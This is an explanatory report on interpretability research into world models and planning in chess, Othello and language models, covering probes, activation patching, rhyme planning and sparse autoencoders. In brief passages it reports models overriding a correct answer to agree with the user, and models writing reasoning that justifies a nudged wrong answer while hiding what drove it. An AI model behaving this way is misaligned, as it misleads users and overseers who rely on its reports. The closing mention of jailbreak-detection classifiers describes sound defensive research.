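Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B performs close to chance after two swaps. It has 80 layers, far more than the parallel method needs for ten swaps, so the theoretical limit can't explain the failure. The model probably either never learned a suitable method or doesn't apply it here.

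Written reasoning helps because it turns a long problem into many short ones. After each swap, the model can write down the new order, which becomes part of its input, so all 80 layers can start from it when they process the next swap. The number of steps the model can take in sequence therefore grows with the amount it writes, and theorists have shown that transformers can in principle solve such step-by-step problems this way. Writing also suits a model that works by looking back at earlier text, since the latest line contains all the information required for the next update. However, GPT-3.5 gained little after the first swap, so a model also has to make each update correctly.

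### Reconstructing a chessboard

Chess allows a closer comparison between game-trained transformers and general-purpose models, because both can receive the same list of moves. How hard it is to track the pieces depends on the notation. Standard notation names the piece, so "Nc6" means that a knight has just moved to c6. The notation that Toshniwal and colleagues used gives only the two squares. After the white moves g1f3, f3e5 and e5c6, a reader has to identify the piece on c6 by tracing it back through e5 and f3 to g1, where a knight starts the game.

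With enough moves, players can also shuffle several pieces around one another, which creates the same problem as the people swapping places. Walker and Lyons (2026) note in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* that theorists have therefore used chess in source-and-target notation as a formal example of state tracking. In the worst case, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would eventually lose track of the pieces.

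Real games are short enough that this matters little. Walker and Lyons trained small networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. They counted a position as correct only if all 75 parts were right. With six layers and roughly 40 million weights, the transformer and three designs that update an internal memory at each move all got more than 99.9% of positions right in human games. In random games of the same length, every design got at least 96.6% right. With only one or two layers, the transformer did much worse than the others. All the designs did worse on longer random games, where the best network got about 80% right. Still, a small transformer can reconstruct ordinary chess positions very reliably when it is trained directly to do so.

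General-purpose models have done much worse. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 human games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write out the board. They then played four random legal moves from the board GPT-4o had written and checked whether the same sequence was legal on the real board. About 60% of these sequences were legal when the game was cut off after 5 moves, compared with 1.5% after 50 moves.

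This is a strict test, since one misplaced piece can make many sequences illegal. GPT-4o also had to write the whole board in a compact code, and a model might represent the position correctly but make mistakes writing it down. Karvonen used probes to test Chess-GPT's internal representation of the board, so the network didn't have to write anything. A fair comparison would require training the same kind of linear probes on a large general-purpose model while it reads a game.

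Evidence about newer models is indirect. In a public benchmark of full games, the best general-purpose models of July 2026 played at about the level of a casual player, and even the most reliable forfeited up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move. Chess-GPT, a tiny network trained only on chess, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. At that rate, it would make at least one illegal move in about 8% of games in which it makes 40 moves. By this rough measure, the best general-purpose models are now about as reliable as Chess-GPT. They may choose legal moves in a different way, since many of them write out their reasoning before they move.

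### Why the whole board, but only one box?

Othello-GPT represents all 64 squares after every move, while CodeLlama seems to represent one box after a question. Neither network necessarily updates an earlier representation, and even Othello-GPT works out much of the board afresh each time.

One explanation is that a complete record of the situation helps a network predict Othello moves but seldom helps it predict ordinary text. The words after "Box 1 contains the" depend on one box. If both networks compute only what they need for the coming predictions, the Othello network will represent the whole board and the language model only a single box.

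Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, make this idea precise. Let φ(s) be a summary of the state s, and π*(s) the best action in that state. A summary is good enough for choosing actions if

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π*(s₁) = π*(s₂)

so that two states with the same summary never require different actions. Such a summary can leave out a great deal. Someone who only has to report how many objects are in each box can forget which objects they are, but then can't say what will happen if the key moves to another box. Predicting the effect of every possible action takes a much fuller summary.

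Li, Cao and Cheung tested this on a planning task in which a model moves objects between containers to reach a target arrangement. Llama 2 13B succeeded in 3% of cases with only examples in the prompt and in 88% after fine-tuning. Probes on the models that did well mostly recovered facts about the next steps, such as which object to pick up, and recovered the full arrangement less well. The researchers also point out that Othello can't distinguish a network that records the full board from one that keeps only what it needs to predict legal moves. The legal moves nearly determine the board, so the second network would keep most of it anyway. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that an Othello network records discs less accurately when they don't affect the next move.

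If the reward explains the difference, training a language model to predict whole situations should make it better at following them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights to predict how simulated worlds, described in text, respond to each action. In a household simulation, the 7-billion-weight model predicted the response exactly 99.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77% and GPT-5 67%, each with three examples in its prompt. Only exact matches counted, so differences in wording account for some of the gap. But the small model also stayed consistent over many steps. Other models chose actions inside its version of the household, and the researchers replayed those actions in the original simulation. The replayed actions succeeded about 96% as often as actions the models chose in the original. The experiment included no probes, and the model could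 still look back at earlier descriptions, so the results show better tracking but not a complete internal record.

Tang and colleagues favour another explanation: the text names the objects needed to answer a later question. "Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1" contains both the key and its new box, so the model can copy the answer from there. The square d4 never appears in an Othello record, so the network has to compute its colour.

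The swapping tasks suggest that naming a person isn't enough for a model to work out where that person is. Llama 3 70B scored close to chance after two swaps, even though the sentences about people in a line name the people in the question. "Ana swaps places with Ben" doesn't give Ana's new position. Looking back at the latest mention works only if that mention settles the answer, as it does in the box task and in much ordinary writing, such as the report from Port Ansel.

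The two explanations overlap, because text that keeps restating the facts gives a model little reward for tracking them. Reward seems to explain more of the evidence. It accounts for the partial records in the planning task, where the text names every object, and for the weak record of irrelevant discs in Othello, where the text names none of the flipped ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training small models on four types of box story. The stories would either name the objects that move or say only "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2", and would ask about either one box at the end or every box after each sentence. If reward is the main cause, the models should form a complete record whenever the questions cover every box, even in stories that name each object as it moves.

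## Does look-ahead in chess networks predict planning in language models?

A record of a chessboard, or of the contents of a box, describes the present. Strong chess players also consider positions that haven't arisen yet, and writers sometimes choose a word to prepare for a later one. Researchers have found signs of both in neural networks. In chess networks they call it *look-ahead*, meaning internal computation about later moves that affects the choice of the present one. In language models they usually call it planning.

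The main chess evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations before each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network alone has a rating above 2600 on Lichess, although it chooses each move after a single pass through its layers. They asked whether it plays this well purely by recognising patterns on the current board, or also by working out what could happen next.

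### One token for each square

The version of Leela they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, rather than pieces of text as in a language model. Each square has its own activations in every layer, and these mostly hold information about that square, so researchers know to look for a future move to h4 in h4's activations. Like AlphaZero, the network receives the board as its input.

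Attention heads in Leela can bring information from any square to any other, whereas those in a language model can bring information to a token only from that token and earlier ones. Leela also outputs a probability for each legal move rather than continuing a sequence. It calculates each probability from the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches.

The difference in training may matter even more. Jenner and colleagues explain that this network learned from the results of searches run by an earlier version of itself, so its training targets reflected what happens several moves later. A language model learns from text by people, who also plan ahead, but it can predict many of their words without working out the plan.

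### Signs of a later move

People can judge many chess positions at a glance, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that were likely to require look-ahead. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They dropped the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers counted each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

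They first used *activation patching*, an intervention that replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the original board through Leela and copied in activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

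ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the network gives that move.

Patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The square where the first move lands and the square that differed between the two boards also mattered, as expected. The largest effect among all the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In the example, the network's choice of the knight move to g6 depends heavily on what it has computed about h4.

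The researchers then looked for how this information reaches the first move. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. One head in layer 12 often had a strong connection from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Removing this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

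Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. For example, a "rook head" mainly connects squares that are a rook's move apart. If the third move puts a rook on h4, rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect.

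Finally, they trained a probe to find where the third move lands. It gives each square y a score

s(y) = (Uh_y) · (Vh_t)

where h_y is the list of activations for that square, h_t is the list for the square where the first move lands, and U and V are matrices fitted on other puzzles. The highest-scoring square was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. But the puzzles favoured this result. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves also land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares. The researchers also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several,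 as a search program does.

They found no comparable effect for the opponent's move in between. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes can read information about the opponent's moves from the same kind of network, even where patching gives no clear evidence that the network uses that information.

### Forgotten puzzles

Look-ahead can also work correctly without determining the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the *logit lens*, feeding Leela's activations after each layer directly into the final output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not in the final output.

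They called these positions "forgotten puzzles". A puzzle counted as forgotten only if the network didn't choose the correct first move but gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

The look-ahead tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and the same connection in layer 12 still mattered. The probe located the third move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

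In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's formulas to measure how the preferred moves at each layer would affect king safety and each side's threats. The early and middle layers favoured attack, and the later ones gave more weight to safety. Adding a direction to the activations near the network's final layer reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

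The recovery supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides the solution, but doesn't prove it. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led the network to solve 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer, so the steering did more than restore answers the network had already found. It may have favoured bold moves, which are often correct in puzzles. With steering, the network also failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved, while gaining 519.

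The training targets don't seem to cause the failure. When the researchers ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

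Leela's network computes the better move and then ranks another above it. This override resembles the Einstellung effect in chess experts, except that those experts missed the better move.

### What counts as planning in a text

A probe can predict a language model's future words even if the model hasn't planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but the model can produce each one from the number before it.

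They therefore say that a model plans for a future word or idea only if it represents that word or idea internally and the representation has two effects. In *forward planning*, the representation causes the model to produce the word at least two tokens later. In *backward planning*, it causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit.

Suppose a model has processed "The capital of Texas" and already represents Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" after "is", the model was planning forward, but probably not backward, because it could predict "is" without representing Austin.

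### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested both kinds of planning with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. If an article and a noun come next, the correct probability of "an" is

P(an) = Σ P(w), summed over the nouns w that take "an".

For example, if "accountant" has a probability of 60%, "auditor" 10% and "bookkeeper" 30%, "an" should get 70%. Predicting the next word well therefore requires information about the word after it, so training can encourage planning even though it scores the model one token at a time.

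The five Qwen-3 models tested, which have 0.6 to 14 billion weights, all wrote "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that required it. But the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always wrote "a", and only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that required it. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights fell in between.

To find out how the models made this choice, the researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that reproduce a layer's calculations using features, only a few of which are active on any one input. At the word "is", features for "accountant" were active in the largest model, and these strengthened other features that promoted "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". Where models had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the models with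 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and a model can write it by default.

One objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single expression, in which case it wouldn't need to plan. To address this, Hanna and Ameisen point to sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is" because the number after it is 1, and "is 1" is much less likely to be a stored expression. Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could do the subtraction but still wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

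This is fairly good evidence of backward planning over a very short distance. It is less clear how general the mechanism is. When the researchers used the planning features to steer the models on other texts, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features may influence the article only where the sentence already calls for one.

### Planning for a rhyme

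Writing a rhyming couplet can involve planning further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found active features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it did not leave the choice of rhyme until the last word.

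Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model more likely to end the next line with "habit". It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, as backward planning requires. Changing the features at other tokens in the carrot couplet had no such effect. In another test, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" produced a line about a meadow.

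Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan. Their published examples are also cases where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in the Qwen-3 models they studied. The larger ones completed more than half of the couplets with an exact rhyme, but they wrote most of the second line without using the planned sound. Features that mark the approaching end of the line then made the model copy the sound of the first line's last word.

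The researchers also replaced the features for the original rhyme with those for a different sound. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But they didn't seem to choose the earlier words to lead up to it. When the researchers deleted the last word and steered the models towards the new sound again, the models found a suitable word about as often after the original line as after the altered one. The best signs of backward planning came from short phrases, such as "in the night", in which the models represented "night" a few words early.

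In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found features that promoted "habit", but these affected the output only at the last word. A good rhyme therefore doesn't show that a model planned it.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Several 2026 studies tried to find where models store information about a coming rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran pairs of prompts with different rhyme words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one to the other. If copying the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, the model uses rhyme information stored there. The table shows how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activations at every layer.

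| Model | Copied at the first line's last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of 14 models with up to 70 billion weights, only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Linear probes could still read the coming rhyme there in the largest model in each of the three families, so in most models the probe found information that had little effect on later computation. When producing the rhyme, these models drew on the last word of the first line, much as models in the box task drew on earlier text to find an object.

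In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Copying only the information that travelled through these heads produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with at most 63% when the researchers replaced all the activations at the line break in a single layer. The percentages are uncertain because the patching tests used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

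*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference to the activations for new lines. They could change the rhyme in every model by adding this difference at the last word of the first line. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's finding.

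Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning by itself. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations is a little like changing the prompt, and a model that looks back at it only when finishing the second line would also respond. To test for planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Second lines written after steering also led towards the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led towards their own.

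This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's test, but the two studies steered their models differently, and the plans may cover only a few words. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering changed the end of a line from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Once the model has written "sun and", "rain" is easy to guess. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that accounted for most of the steering effect mattered mainly towards the end of the line. A model that prepares a rhyme two or three words ahead could pass Maar and colleagues' test without planning the whole line.

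In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model. They trained one network to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. At the line break, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", edited the other words to match, and steered the model using the difference between the activations produced from the original and edited descriptions. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the steering result is better evidence than the descriptions themselves. The experiment used only one couplet, but it suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't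 the only model that plans rhymes.

### Plans in code and stories

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because researchers know roughly where the planned word should appear. Most writing has no such fixed point, but code sometimes has something close to one. Nainani and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B to write a program that sorts pairs by their second item. Programmers usually do this by giving the sorting command an extra instruction containing the number 1, which refers to the second item because many programming languages count from 0. A feature for the 1 was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without the instruction, and the program failed. The model planned in some programming tasks and improvised in others, and sometimes switched between the two within one program.

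The evidence for planning is weaker over longer distances. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that activations in Llama and Qwen models predict distant tokens much less well than nearby ones, at least in a task where the models generate random samples. The predictions improved as the models generated more text. That could reflect a firmer plan, but a longer text also gives more clues about what comes next.

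Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, dealt with this difficulty by comparing probes on activations with predictors that received only the text. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 2,000 stories, then labelled each main event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was, but they clearly beat the text-only predictors only for the next event. A probe can succeed without having found a plan. If a story opens with a family quarrel, for instance, anyone reading it could guess that relationships will change later.

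The researchers also steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the direction that predicted a change in relationships. At high strengths, steering increased or decreased how often such changes occurred, as intended, with some loss of quality. Similar steering failed on Gemma in a small trial, even though probes worked about as well on that model.

### How far the chess result extends

Language models also look ahead, but in a limited sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku and several open models represent a later word and choose earlier words to suit it. Most of the evidence from open models concerns plans of a few words, and the ability varies with the model and the task. A planned word is also simpler than a planned chess move. A model that represents "accountant" only has to choose an article that fits, while Leela's third move has to take account of what an opponent will do and can justify giving up a piece now.

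The detailed mechanism of look-ahead in chess networks doesn't extend to language models. Leela already has a token for the square h4, where it can store information about a future rook move. A language model has no token for a word it hasn't written yet, so it has to store any plan for that word at an earlier token, such as a line break. Attention heads carry the relevant information in both cases, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because they do so in almost everything a transformer computes. The mechanism also differs between language models, and Maar and colleagues found that even within one model, different heads were used for rhymes and for answers to questions.

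The location of a computation can also change within a single chess network. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights, and measured how much each attention head contributed to moves that attack a king and queen at once. The average depth of these contributions increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers. If changing the rating can shift the computation within one network, there is little reason to expect a language model to have the same arrangement.

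It is still unclear whether the failure pattern extends to language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which language models had a correct answer in their middle layers but gave a wrong one after misleading examples, or because they favoured agreeing with the user. So a later preference can override a correct answer in these models too, but the studies don't show that the answer came from look-ahead.

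The sentence "there are 1 dog" is a closer parallel, since the model can work out the number but still writes the wrong verb, though the cause may be different. When the middle-sized Qwen models wrongly wrote "a" instead of "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. Their plan was probably too weak to affect the article, whereas Leela had already ranked the winning move first.

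Training may explain why planning is weaker in language models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text penalizes a failure to plan only slightly. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalized for that token, but training then supplies the correct "an" and the model can continue from there. Leela's network, by contrast, learns from search results that already take later moves into account. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Its method trains language models to compute several steps ahead internally before producing a token, and improved results on planning tasks such as Sudoku compared with ordinary training.

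### Planning in written reasoning

All these experiments concern plans in a model's activations, but a model can also plan in its written reasoning. It might write "rabbit and habit both rhyme, and rabbit suits the carrot", then compose the line. Maar and colleagues call a plan *explicit* if it appears in the output and *implicit* if it is only in the activations. With an explicit plan, as with written reasoning in the swapping tasks, the model is no longer limited by its number of layers. It can also compare alternatives and correct itself.

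Success at a task that requires planning therefore doesn't show that a model can plan implicitly. A model that solves a chess puzzle by writing out several continuations resembles Leela with its search switched on, but Jenner and colleagues studied Leela with search off. Weak planning within one pass also doesn't limit what a model can work out in writing. Sandmann and colleagues found that search recovers many of the forgotten puzzles given enough time, and written reasoning might recover an answer that a single pass would override.

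The two kinds of planning can also occur together. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases, the answer was probably influencing the activations before the model wrote its argument. The written plan can therefore leave out what determined the answer.

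## Do interpretability tools tested on games work on large models?

The features for "accountant" and "rabbit" came from tools that break activations into parts without being given a list of facts to look for. Researchers have tested such tools on chess and Othello networks, where they can check the output against the real board. A tool may work on language models even where a finding from games doesn't apply to them. For example, a tool that recovers Othello-GPT's whole board might also recover whatever CodeLlama stores about a single box. But with a language model, researchers seldom have a correct answer to check against.

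### Finding features without labels

Researchers need labels to train a linear probe, so they can only use it to find facts they have already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Let x be the 512 activations that Othello-GPT has for one move. The autoencoder gives each of, say, 4,096 features a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero or more, and rebuilds the activations as

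x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and b is a fixed list of numbers. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the inputs that make a feature most active and try to work out what it stands for.

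Hanna and Ameisen used a *transcoder*. It has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to produce the output of a layer's feed-forward part, which contains the layer's neurons, from that part's input. Its features therefore describe steps in the network's computation rather than what the activations contain, as an autoencoder's features do.

Both tools can meet their training targets with the wrong features. Suppose a model has one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig", and a text about pigs activates both with strength 1. An accurate pair of features incurs a penalty of 2λ. But the autoencoder can also learn a "pig" feature whose direction is the sum of the two, and leave its "mammal" feature inactive for pigs. This reconstructs the activations equally well, with a penalty of only λ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these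 methods, describes a real case of this *absorption* in the language model Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words beginning with S was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

### Marking features against a chessboard

In a board game, researchers can check for such errors. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two networks, Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT. They listed every possible fact about which piece is on which square, such as "there is a white knight on f3" (768 facts for chess and 128 for Othello), and compared the autoencoders' features with the list in two ways.

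The first measure, *coverage*, asks whether single features match single facts. A feature's precision P is the share of its active cases in which the fact is true, and its recall R is the share of true cases in which it is active. The two combine into

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 100 positions have a knight on f3, and a feature is active in 60 of them and in 20 positions without a knight there. The feature's precision (P) is then 0.75, its recall (R) is 0.6 and its F₁ is 0.67. Coverage is the average, over all the facts, of the highest F₁ that any feature achieves for each fact.

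The second measure, *board reconstruction*, can use several features to identify the same fact. The researchers used 1,000 games to find features with a precision of at least 0.95 for some fact. In another 1,000 games, they marked a fact as true whenever any of its features was active, and scored the resulting board with F₁. The table shows the best results.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
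|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders clearly found something the networks had learned. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage, probably because many features represent part of a fact or several facts together. A feature for a castled king with its rook and pawns would reliably indicate each of those pieces, but it would miss the same rook in other board positions.

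Linear probes did better on every measure. They had the advantage of training on the right answers, but their success also shows that the network contained information the autoencoders missed. Without the probes, a coverage of 0.48 could have meant that the network itself recorded only about half the facts.

Knowing the board also let researchers catch a misleading score. According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders on an early layer of the chess network scored 0.52 on board reconstruction, although linear probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, so a feature could match their positions without tracking the game. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

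The measures still depend on which facts the researchers chose. Chess-GPT also represents the strength of the players, but a feature for player strength would score zero if the chosen facts covered only pieces and squares.

### Taking a whole chess network apart

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied these tools to every layer of a version of Leela's network. They used transcoders for the feed-forward parts and a similar method, *low-rank sparse attention*, for the attention heads. Each attention feature carries a single number between squares, so researchers can see which square the information came from. Each layer has 16,384 features of each kind, of which 30 are active on any given square.

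Because each of Leela's tokens is a square on the board, Lin and colleagues could see where a feature was active, guess what it meant, write the guess as a chess rule, and count how often the rule matched the feature's activity.

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight is here | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's bishops can reach this square | 98.7% | 85.8% |
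| A pawn can capture an opponent's piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The opponent's queen threatens checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Low recall may mean that the rule is broader than the feature, which might respond to only one kind of checkmate threat. The 21 features published with such scores come from almost half a million, so the scores show that some features closely match chess ideas, but not how common such features are. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features' activity seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for ordinary neurons.

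Interventions showed that some of the features affect Leela's moves. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature, which marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row, was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. Switching off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%. Removing the g2 pawn had almost the same effect, although the checkmate works with or without it. The researchers had used the tool to locate a flaw in Leela's judgement that the move probabilities don't explain.

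Lin and colleagues then compared how Leela arrives at rival moves. For each of its two favourite moves in a position, they took V₁ and V₂, the sets of 100 features that most affected each move's probability, and calculated

overlap = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

The average was 7.1%, equivalent to sharing about 13 of the 100 features. It fell to 1.6% when Leela strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for its rival. Leela therefore seems to work on rival moves in parallel. Jenner and colleagues had left open whether it does, because they followed only one line of play. However, the experiment compares first moves, so it doesn't show that Leela follows a separate continuation for each. Leela's output stage, which scores each move from two squares, also encourages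 separate features for rival moves.

The sparse parts reproduce the network imperfectly. They account for more than 60% of the variation in the output of each part they replace, and some of their features remain unexplained.

### Scoring features in language models

Researchers have no list of the features a language model should contain, so they evaluate autoencoders indirectly. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight indirect measures and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders trained on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. In one test, a language model describes a feature in words and then uses the description to predict when the feature is active. In another, researchers edit features to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, then check whether it still associates Paris with the French language.

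The measures often gave conflicting results. Developers usually try to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, but success at this didn't reliably predict success on the other measures. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved the rebuilt activations and the descriptions but worsened absorption in nearly every design.

Some of the measures are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of them and recommended abandoning two. At some settings, both gave autoencoders lower scores as training went on. Chanin also tested the measures on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. One of the two rejected measures ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. When Chanin compared close variants of one autoencoder design on Gemma, only 7 of 34 versions of the measures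 reliably distinguished them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an autoencoder scores when it learns much less. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest on a language model's activations.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
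| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features. They don't show that training achieves nothing, since the partly random versions still learned a good deal. The researchers also trained four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but one recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

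### Comparing the tools on a practical task

If researchers can't check the features directly, they can test whether the features help with a useful task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such features to detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on requests that included some *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), then tested them on requests with different jailbreaks. They expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features to handle the new jailbreaks better than a linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns anywhere in the activations.

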